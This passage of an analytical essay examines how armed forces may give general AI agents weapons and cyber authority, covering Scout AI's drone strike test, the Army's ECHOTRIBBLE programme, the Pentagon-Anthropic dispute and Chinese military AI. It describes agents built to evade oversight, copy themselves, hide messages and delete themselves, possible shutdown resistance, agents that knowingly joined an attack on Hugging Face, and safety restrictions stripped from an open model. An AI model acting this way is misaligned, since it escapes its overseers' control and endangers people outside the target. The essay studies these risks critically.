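Researchers tried out COA-GPT, an experimental aid for drafting courses of action, at Fort Irwin in California, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Sea Hunter is a crewless American ship that tracks submarines under only "sparse remote supervisory control", according to an article in War on the Rocks. Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s, circles an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it.

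Harpy is a narrow component, so a system can reach the highest step of weapons access without being a general-purpose agent. Armed forces had weapons that strike without approval decades before useful language models existed. The steps also do not measure how much harm a system could do. An agent that only advises a president on nuclear forces could contribute to a far worse disaster than a drone that hits the wrong radar.

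Human approval can provide very little control over a strike. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, questions whether control is meaningful if an operator approves a target that a neural network chose for reasons the operator cannot follow. Agent Network formally only prepares strikes, but an officer who gets its target options within seconds, and has only seconds to choose, may add little to the decision.

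### Who approved the strike on the truck

The best-known test of language models commanding weapons, which Will Knight described in Wired in February 2026, took place at a military base in central California. In the test, run by the American start-up Scout AI, an operator gave an order in ordinary language to send a ground vehicle to a checkpoint and use two drones to destroy a blue truck. A large model interpreted the order and sent commands to smaller models on the vehicle and the drones. The vehicle drove off and released the drones, which searched for the truck. A model on one of the drones then gave the command to fly at the truck and set off the explosive.

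A person approved this strike by ordering it and describing the target. Knight reports no second approval after a drone found the truck. Artillery crews also fire at places that somebody chose earlier, but they are given coordinates, whereas the drone had to match a description to something it saw. If another blue truck had been parked nearby, no person would have been there to tell the two apart. A company's demonstration with one truck in a known area is weak evidence of how often such a mistake would happen in a war.

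Scout AI used an openly available model and removed its restrictions, so the limits that some AI companies place on weapons use did not apply.

In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit offered $100 million in prizes for software that would let commanders direct groups of drones and other unmanned vehicles in plain language. Commanders would state the effect they wanted, the limits, the timing and the priorities. They could require a person to approve each strike, but a commander in a hurry could leave out that requirement. The prize suggests that the Pentagon wants such software, but it isn't evidence of what any language model can do with an armed swarm.

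### What the Army asked for

Biddle (2026) brought ECHOTRIBBLE to wide attention on 19 October with *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, an article in The Intercept that drew on documents the Army had circulated to possible contractors. The programme belongs to Army Cyber Command, which has led the Army's network defence and hacking since 2010. The command runs it with the Army Cyber Technology and Innovation Center and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a non-profit in Augusta, Georgia, that connects the Army with technology companies.

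According to CFIC's project page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including in networks with no outside connection. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, also found slides on CFIC's website from a June meeting with companies. In one example on the slides, the software starts on a single laptop and spreads to a tablet and two computers nearby, with a separate copy for each.

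Other reported requirements come from the documents that Biddle obtained, which Stanciuc had not seen. A list of answers to contractors' questions describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. It defines neutralising a target as disabling it, temporarily or completely, or deleting it. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, the agents should report back to the Army as little as possible, hide any messages they must send, and delete themselves when finished. Operators can set triggers beforehand that determine what and where the agents attack. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* adds that the Army wants the agents to be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior".

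The triggers make it hard to place ECHOTRIBBLE among the five steps. If an officer named a particular server as the target, the agent would strike after approval, much as Scout AI's drones do. If the officer only described a kind of target, the agent would strike without approval, as Harpy does. In both cases the officer's last decision could come days before the attack, and the agent would choose everything in between, including whose computers to pass through.

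Nobody has confirmed that a working tool exists. CFIC received 65 proposals, heard presentations from five companies in early October and chose one on 8 October without naming it. In the June slides, delivery of a prototype was planned for around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. That date looks optimistic, since the chosen company was still waiting for a contract. The Army also wants lightweight software, which may limit its ability, because the most capable models need much more computing power than a laptop has. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions, including what it would do to prevent unintended damage.

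### The same behaviour, requested

AI companies and safety researchers would treat much of what the Army wants as a sign of danger in any other agent.

| What the Army wants | What it would look like if nobody had asked for it |
|---|---|
| The agent works with minimal human oversight | Evasion of supervision |
| It copies itself to other devices | Autonomous replication |
| It reports little and hides its messages | Deception of its operators |
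| It deletes itself when it has finished | Destruction of evidence |
| It enters other people's computers and disables them | An attack like the one in July |

The Army wants the agent to hide from the enemy, but hiding also makes it harder for the Army to see what the agent is doing. Radio silence protects a submarine and creates the same problem, but the submarine's captain is a person whom the navy has known for twenty years. Defense One (2026) quotes a specialist, Pashkov, who says the danger was never a dumb agent but a confident one running without a leash or a logbook. An agent that reports little and then erases itself leaves little record of what it did.

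Under these requirements, an agent could spread or be impossible to stop without having developed aims of its own. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent that copied itself to a hundred computers could be perfectly aligned with its users. It could also keep running after an officer ordered it to stop, because the order might never reach a network with no outside connection. This would not strictly be shutdown resistance, since the agent would not have received the order, but the effect on the computers' owners would be the same.

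The design could also lead the agent to resist outright when its own side tries to stop it. The agent would have to keep working while the enemy's security staff tried to remove it, so its developers would presumably train it to treat attempts to stop it as hostile. It would then need a way to recognise a stop order from its own side. Signed orders could provide that, but the agent would have to listen for them, and the Army wants to minimise such contact.

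Misalignment could still make matters worse. By OpenAI's account, its agents brought a habit of collaboration from training into the July test. A model trained to copy itself and conceal its messages could carry over those more dangerous habits in the same way. Self-copying would also stop being a warning sign. Engineers at an AI company should stop an agent immediately if an alert shows that it has started copying itself, but an officer running ECHOTRIBBLE would see the same alert as progress. To notice a problem, the officer would need to know which computers the agent was supposed to enter and how many copies it was supposed to make.

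David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous". He pointed out that AI systems have already knowingly attacked systems that were not their targets. The transcripts from July support this claim, although those agents ran without their usual safeguards.

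The Army's requirement that the agent delete itself could make it safer. Deletion needs no message, so an enemy could not keep the agent running permanently by faking one. A time limit would work even if the agent had misunderstood its task. But every copy has to delete itself. If each of 50 copies had an independent 1% chance of failing to do so, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

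### NotPetya and software that adapts

Cyber weapons could spread beyond their targets long before anyone connected them to a language model. On 27 June 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence released a program called NotPetya through an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. It spread from computer to computer without further instructions and scrambled their data beyond recovery. Within hours it had reached the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. It even hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion.

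NotPetya's damage was a tenth of the $100 billion that one study of AI risks counted as catastrophic. It shows that a narrow program with no goals and no ability to change its plans can do enormous damage just by spreading.

A small increase in how often a program copies itself can make it spread much further. Suppose each copy makes R further copies on average before it deletes itself. If R is below 1, one launch produces an average of 1/(1 − R) copies in total, including the original. An R of 0.9 gives 10 copies, and 0.98 gives 50. If R is above 1, the program can keep spreading until it runs out of computers it can reach. The designers of a fixed program can estimate R on a test network, though they may get it wrong. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself much more often than he had intended and disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet.

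An agent's R would depend partly on the choices it made in networks that nobody had tested. In July, agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for other agents to help them. An agent that could copy itself might respond to being blocked by making more copies to look for other ways in, which would raise R when the operation was going badly.

Adaptation would also make the agent harder to contain. Within a day of the NotPetya attack, a security researcher discovered that a file with a certain name would protect a computer from it. This worked everywhere because every copy of NotPetya behaved the same way and could not respond to defences. An adaptive agent that was blocked in one network might change its approach in the next.

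Adaptation could also prevent damage. NotPetya had no way to distinguish a Ukrainian ministry from a Danish port terminal, but an agent that read a few documents on a computer might realise that it was in a hospital and leave. Fixed programs can be selective too. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, spread to roughly 100,000 computers around 2010, but it checked for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment before doing any damage, so it sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and left nearly everything else alone. Engineers could inspect that check before release, but they cannot inspect an agent's future judgement about whether a computer belongs to a hospital.

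The most sensible design might combine an agent that finds its way through the network with a fixed check that controls the destructive part. ECHOTRIBBLE's triggers might amount to such a check, but they would limit only what the agent destroyed on arrival. The agent could still break things along the way. Hyrum Anderson, who heads the AI security firm Abundant, told Biddle that an agent might pass through an American water utility because the enemy had set up its command post there, and take the utility down too.

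Cyber Command, which directs hacking operations for all the US armed forces, thinks its existing rules cover such dangers. Its first AI officer, Novotny, argued in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that a team training a model to hack an entire country would know beforehand about the hospitals and schools. That knowledge helps if the agent stays on the routes its planners considered. But if they planned an attack on a coastal radar and the agent decided to go through hospital computers in a third country, they might have no list of those hospitals.

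The worst case for the strait would be nuclear. Suppose the navy releases such an agent against the neighbour's coastal radars, and one copy follows a connection into the early-warning network of the neighbour's nuclear-armed ally. The ally's engineers notice the intrusion, but the copy deletes itself before they can study it, so they have less to examine than Petrov did. The ally cannot tell whether the intrusion was an accident or the start of an attack. The navy's government might not know that the intrusion had happened, and although it could truthfully deny having ordered it, it would have no records to prove this.

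### Loosening the guardrails

Army Cyber Command's current practice is much more cautious than ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told a conference on 12 October that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. He was describing Task Force Lexington, which has been training agents for defensive and offensive roles since April. In August, he said that the command had not let any agent accept operational risk by itself, according to TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*.

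The caution is meant to be temporary. Eubank described giving agents more freedom as they prove themselves, and asked how the command could "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* outlines an earlier plan in which even semi-autonomous agents were not expected until 2033, but ECHOTRIBBLE's project page calls for minimal oversight in 2026.

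Eubank said that so far none of the agents had strayed. This is encouraging, but supervised work in a sandbox and on the Army's own network is mostly evidence about f_g, how often an agent fails. It is weak evidence about c_g, because someone checks the work before a mistake can spread, and no enemy is there to misread it.

The command treats each agent like a new human operator, with training, qualification and gradually increasing trust. The article in War on the Rocks recommends something similar, on the grounds that subordinates, unlike tools, break rules. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at RAND, doubts the comparison. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that the military trusts 19-year-old Marine corporals with live ammunition because they know enough about the world to recognise a bad idea, and that current public AI does not. In the July transcripts, many of the agents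 recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined it anyway, which suggests a different problem. A corporal who did that could face a court martial, and that threat is part of what makes corporals trustworthy, but an agent that has deleted itself cannot even be questioned.

The Army may also loosen its rules fastest when mistakes are most dangerous. After a wargame about a cyber war in the Indo-Pacific, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked whether the amount of human involvement should depend on the situation, and suggested to reporters that the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime (Breaking Defense). He was talking about defending American networks against attacks that arrive faster than people can respond, where the case for speed is strong. If commanders applied the same reasoning to offensive agents, they would give those agents the most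 freedom during a crisis with a nuclear power, when an intrusion into the wrong network would be most likely to start a war.

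## Whether the US military will arm general agents: the 2026 strategy and the break with Anthropic

Pugh was talking about a future conflict, but Hegseth had already told the whole Pentagon to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He gave that instruction in the department's AI strategy, the memorandum of 9 January 2026 that launched Agent Network. Within seven weeks, one of the memorandum's orders had led to a public break with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

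### What the strategy orders

In the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth says he wants an "AI-first" fighting force that stays ahead of its rivals. Seven projects are supposed to set the pace. Besides Agent Network, the combat projects are Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI, and Ender's Foundry, which develops simulations. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant concerns deterrence, but Hegseth describes it too vaguely to tell what it will do. GenAI.mil offers commercial models to three million staff, and Enterprise Agents automates office work.

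| Deadline | Order |
|---|---|
| 7 days | Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal |
| 30 days | Each service, command and agency names at least three more AI projects to speed up |
| 90 days | The AI office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models |
| 180 days (8 July) | Contracts for AI services include standard "any lawful use" language |
| Six months (9 July) | Each of the seven projects gives a first demonstration |
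| Within 30 days of a model's public release | The department can deploy the model |

The department has found it hard to move this fast. When it launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini in December 2025, officials said that other companies' models would soon follow. The next two arrived on 31 August, almost nine months later, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

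Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define "imperfect alignment", which in AI research means misalignment. Hegseth repeated the argument in a speech at SpaceX three days later.

He could be right even if agents make a catastrophe more likely, because the formula for added risk leaves out what a country gains by winning wars. In the first section's invented example, a navy that deployed the agent raised its yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.0007. Suppose a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as losing a war. Deploying the agent would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of losing a war by more than 20 × 0.0007, or 1.4 percentage points. A government that expects a major war might believe the agent would do this. But the gain has to be measured against a navy that already has fast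 narrow components, and Hegseth estimates neither the risk of catastrophe nor the risk of losing a war.

Several of his orders would also make failures more likely. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, and he creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may face budget changes. He asks for measures of deployment speed, use and effect on missions, but not of accidents or errors.

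### The two limits Anthropic kept

The Pentagon had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The uses included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

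On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive explained the weapons limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported the partly autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to American defence. But he considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and said the guardrails such weapons would need do not exist. He offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but said it did not accept.

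The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude. Amodei said that officials had threatened to drop the company, to label it a supply-chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it remove the limits. He called the last two threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement and was asking only to use the model lawfully.

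On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others, as WFMD reports. Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He formally did so on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Event |
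|---|---|---|
| March | Federal district court in Northern California | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks most of the government's measures |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC | Three judges refuse to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | Northern California | Lin rules for Anthropic on the first law and blocks that designation permanently |
| 25 September | Washington | The judges uphold the second designation by two votes to one |
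| 13 October | Washington | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | Washington | The government asks the court to refuse |

Lin called the government's evidence "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. The appeals court reached a different result mainly because the second law is broader. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system, while the second covers "any person". The dissenting judge thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

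The second designation therefore stands for now, and Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. In September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Maven. The lawyer Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because that court has reversed similar rulings before. As of late November the court had not decided whether to do so.

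### When a model refuses

The appeals court relied partly on Claude's past behavior. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, but the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could send updates.

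The Pentagon has a good argument for its position. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that an army cannot plan with confidence if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A rifle manufacturer does not approve each battle. A language model can also refuse at a moment that neither the manufacturer nor the army chose. If the agent in the strait refused to plan an air strike, the staff could plan it themselves, but if it refused to direct interceptors during a missile attack, ships could sink before anyone took over.

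However, a refusal can also prevent a disaster. At least one agent declined to take part in the July attack on Hugging Face. A department that buys only models that never refuse would lose that check, along with the refusals that obstruct its work. It could instead ask for different behaviour in different roles, as with the rules for lost contact, so that an agent might refuse to plan an unlawful strike but always continue to defend a ship.

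At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said of Claude that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, so replacing Claude with one of them removes Anthropic's objections but does not make the military's model easier to predict.

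Anthropic's limits would have prevented fewer uses than the public argument suggested. They did not stop Claude from advising, or from preparing strikes that an officer then approves, so an agent built on Claude could have done everything the Pentagon says Agent Network does. In June, an interviewer asked Amodei about an American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that, according to Amnesty International, killed 156 people. He said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that any such use would not have crossed the company's limits. Anthropic has also said that operational decisions belong to the military.

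### What other developers accepted

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Anthropic was left out (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It published a clause under which its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic's limit was similar but would have applied even where no rule required human control. The Pentagon could therefore widen what OpenAI's model may do by changing department policy.

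Employees may resist these terms more than their companies do. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google workers had asked the company's chief scientist for limits on military use similar to Anthropic's. In 2018, staff protests led Google to let its Project Maven contract lapse, but this time the company signed.

The dispute has also made safeguards riskier for developers to adopt. Seventeen former national security officials argued in an October court filing that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also said that the Pentagon remained interested in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which has advanced hacking abilities, so excluding the company has drawbacks for the military too.

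### What Directive 3000.09 requires

If a contract's only limit is lawful use, it forbids only what the rules already forbid. No American law bans autonomous weapons. The main rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. A commander who decides where and when to switch on a weapon such as Harpy, knowing how it behaves, may have exercised enough judgement.

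Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Most new kinds of autonomous weapon that use lethal force need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

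Under the rule on lost communications, a semi-autonomous weapon on a crewless vehicle may not choose new targets if its link fails, but it may continue against targets that an authorised operator has already selected. This rule is harder to apply to general agents. In Scout AI's test, the operator selected the truck only by describing it. If the link had failed and the drone had found a different blue truck, it would have been unclear whether the operator had already selected that truck.

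Hegseth's strategy neither mentions nor changes the directive, though he orders the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. Because the directive is department policy, not a statute, the Barrier Removal Board might claim the power to waive parts of it. Since late 2023, Congress has required the department to report any change to the directive within 30 days, so it should learn of any rewrite.

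The strategy and the directive are already in tension over testing. The directive requires further tests for any weapon that changes after its operational tests, to check that its safety features still work. If the department replaces the language model in a weapon every time a new one comes out, it has to either repeat those tests several times a year or make them much shorter.

The directive has two gaps that matter for general agents. It covers weapons, so software that proposes targets to an officer does not need the senior review, even if the officer approves every proposal without reading it. It also excludes cyber capabilities, so the three officials would not have to review an ECHOTRIBBLE agent that could choose a computer network and disable it without human approval.

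### Ten projects and three staff

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on 14 October on how well the Pentagon follows its own AI principles. It surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 projects that use AI. Some of the 10 identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance data or help with tactical decisions.

According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the department's six tenets of responsible AI, which date from 2021 and include testing and real-time monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

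The first result is not alarming by itself, because a team that has found a risk can act on it. A safety engineer would worry more about a weapons project that had found no risks. The third result is worse. An interception system keeps the same software until someone updates it, but after six months of use an agent can meet a situation that no tester imagined, and people will learn of a failure in time only if they are monitoring the agent.

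Ten projects cannot show how common these problems are, and the GAO did not choose them at random. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told reporters that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets are not binding rules. Most of the officials had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets.

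The findings about the office responsible for the tenets are firmer. In February it had filled three of its 10 posts, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, and that the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. In September, three Democratic senators wrote that the department might be adopting AI faster than it could govern it.

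In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill covering suppliers with AI contracts worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their models and report past cases in which models evaded safeguards or took unprompted actions. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report worrying behaviour by a model after finding it to be material. Every 90 days they would have to certify that their information was still correct.

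The seven-day rule might not have required OpenAI to report the first signs of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the test after the June alert, so they might well not have judged the alert material, and the seven days would not have begun. The bill would still have required a report in July. It would give the Pentagon information about its suppliers but would not restrict which weapons the Pentagon gives their models.

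### Why an armed force might be especially likely

A useful comparison is whether armed forces are more willing than civilian firms to let a general agent do something dangerous without asking a person first. For a firm, that might mean letting an agent operate a power station, move a client's money or change a hospital's software. Comparing how likely armed forces and firms are to connect an agent to a weapon is less useful, because armed forces own nearly all the weapons.

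| | US armed forces | Civilian firms |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of being slow | Lives, and possibly a war | Customers and profit |
| Who learns about failures | Often only people with security clearance | Customers, journalists, courts and regulators |
| Who pays for failures | The public, and sometimes the commander's career | The firm, through damages, insurance and lost business |
| Interference | An enemy that jams and deceives | Mostly criminals |
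| Outside permission | Little is needed in war | Regulators can withdraw it |

Speed is the usual argument for arming AI. A ship facing 40 drones at once cannot wait for an officer to consider each one. Jamming is a second argument, because a drone that has lost its radio link must either give up or continue without an operator. Both arguments are strong, but they favour autonomy much more than generality. In Ukraine, where each side jams the other's drones, manufacturers have added narrow software that keeps a drone on its target after the link fails. A language model that reasoned for 30 seconds would use half of the minute that the Patriot crew had in 2003.

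Generality becomes more useful when a mission is long, conditions keep changing and the system cannot contact its operators. A crewless submarine or an agent in an enemy network might go for weeks without orders. A narrow component could handle little that its designers had not expected, so a commander would have to choose between a general agent and no mission. Civilian firms rarely face that choice because they can usually send an engineer.

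Armed forces are also more secretive than civilian industries, so commanders may not hear about each other's mistakes and may repeat them. Outside researchers published an account of the Hugging Face attack within six weeks of its announcement, but the public learned about the false report on the Chinese ship only months later, from anonymous sources.

Legal liability is weaker too. Since 1950 the Supreme Court has barred service members from suing the government over injuries that arise from their service. It also protects many contractors that build equipment to government-approved specifications. A firm whose agent killed its own employees would have no such protection from the public authorities.

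Civilian regulators can act quickly against a dangerous product. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks later, and General Motors eventually stopped funding the business. But in Iraq, commanders kept Patriot batteries in service after they shot down a friendly aircraft, because they still feared Iraqi missiles, and the batteries later shot down another.

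The Pentagon's leaders are adding to the pressure. Hegseth told staff that "speed wins; speed dominates", in a speech that Air University published. He also announced a new command for autonomous warfare in the autumn of 2026. In 2025 he cut the office that independently tests major weapons to about half its size. Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, see the rapid adoption of commercial models as a change in who has authority to make decisions. An officer who refuses to use an agent now has to explain the refusal to superiors who measure adoption.

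### Why it might not be

Commanders have personal reasons for caution that few executives share. The law of war makes them responsible for attacks they order, and a navy can end a captain's career over an accident. After two American destroyers collided with merchant ships in 2017, killing 17 sailors, the US Navy dismissed the admiral in charge of its fleet in the western Pacific, though he had been on neither ship. A commander who cannot predict what an agent will do has good reason not to let it control missiles.

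Armed forces also want weapons that behave the same way every time. Britain's air force bought Brimstone, a missile that could find armoured vehicles by radar after launch. In Afghanistan, the rules on using force required a person to identify the target, so the air force paid for a version that the crew could guide with a laser. This is a rare recorded case of an armed force spending money to restore human control over a weapon's targeting. However, Britain was fighting insurgents who had no air force, and it might have chosen differently against an enemy with hundreds of tanks.

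Officers have raised objections themselves, as Shanahan has about nuclear command. Eubank insists on a human in the loop, which is current policy at Army Cyber Command. These objections may not prevent adoption. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed his colleagues and found that they support adopting AI weapons they do not trust, which he calls a trust paradox.

Much of the military's present use of general models is also routine. According to Vincent's article on GenAI.mil, ChatGPT there supports planning, policy, logistics and administration on unclassified networks, and staff can use it to fill out travel forms. The department needed almost nine months to add a chatbot to its website, and putting one in a missile may take much longer.

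The Pentagon may never need to arm a general agent if suppliers can make smaller military models that are good enough. A model trained for one job, such as turning an officer's orders into routes for drones, can run without a connection and is easier to test than a frontier model, which can also do many unrelated things, such as break into servers. But small companies can also strip an open general model of its restrictions, as Scout AI did.

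Civilian firms have gone further with general agents than the armed forces have. OpenAI ran well over a thousand of them at once with little supervision and without needing outside approval. Firms can also deploy agents in far greater numbers, since a bank or software company needs only a contract and a login. Competition pushes them to do so, and the damage often falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face.

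On this evidence, armed forces are especially likely to give narrow systems the authority to kill, because they have done so for decades and the reasons for it grow stronger as weapons get faster. The case that they are especially likely to give general agents dangerous authority is much weaker. Firms will probably do that sooner and more often, but an armed force that did it would be slower to discover mistakes and would have more reasons to continue after discovering them.

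The difference also depends on the step of weapons access. Agent Network is already meant to prepare strikes, and the January prize for directing drones in plain language points towards strikes that a person approves once. General agents that attack without approval will probably appear first in cyber operations, because the Army has asked for such agents, the missions are long and out of contact, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply there.

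## Rivalry and political control: China's army and its AI commander

The American argument for speed assumes that a rival will not wait, and Washington worries most about China. Chinese leaders also want AI for war, but they have a reason American generals don't share for keeping machines out of command. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Communist Party, which has long guarded against losing control of the army.

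### The commander in the laboratory

Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, published in the South China Morning Post in 2024, described a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University. A team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing gave the program supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA.

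Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, a reworded copy of the newspaper's story, adds that the program identified new threats, drew up plans and changed them when a battle went badly, without anyone intervening. It searched its memory for a similar situation and settled for a plan that was good enough, much as experienced officers do when time is short. The researchers could adjust its personality, and they limited its memory so that it would forget things, as people do.

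The program stood in for senior commanders in simulations. The PLA tests its plans for places such as Taiwan by simulating them many times, and each simulation needs a top commander to react to surprises. Senior officers are too few and too busy to do this hundreds of times.

Jia's team kept the program in the laboratory because of an old rule, "The Party commands the gun". Only the Central Military Commission, the Party body that runs the armed forces, may mobilise the PLA. Chen adds that drones and robotic dogs at the front are getting more freedom to move and the power to fire. The rule therefore limits who may direct a war much more strictly than which machines may fire in one.

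*Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) appears to describe the same project. Its abstract presents a design as a feasible solution but reports no results from war games. Neither the abstract nor the press accounts mention a language model, so the virtual commander is weak evidence about general-purpose agents. It may be more like Prophet 1.0, a Chinese program that beat human teams by seven games to one in a 2017 wargaming contest, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*.

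### What Chinese sources can establish

The press has overstated Chinese military research before. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* examined another South China Morning Post story, about a military AI that researchers had supposedly tested with Baidu's chatbot. The journal article behind the story only proposed such a system. The reported test was a question the researchers typed into public chatbots.

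That is a reason to be cautious about a more recent claim from the same newspaper, reported in The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*. In simulated amphibious landings, an AI system reportedly made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders. But the 90% accuracy figure measures how well the system picked out relevant information, so it does not show that its decisions were good.

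The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, according to a note accompanying *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* on the forum LessWrong. A Western analyst who always chooses the first meaning could mistake documents about chatbots for evidence that China is racing to build superhuman machines.

Procurement notices are better evidence, because an army that asks companies for bids probably intends to buy something. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another described several large models working together on video, speech, text and code. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months,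 which suggests they were for experiments. None was for a major weapons system.

Later requests name particular language models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a system, built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that would command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The range would be for practice, and the notice does not include a request for agents that would spread through a real enemy's network, although the functions it lists sound like ECHOTRIBBLE.

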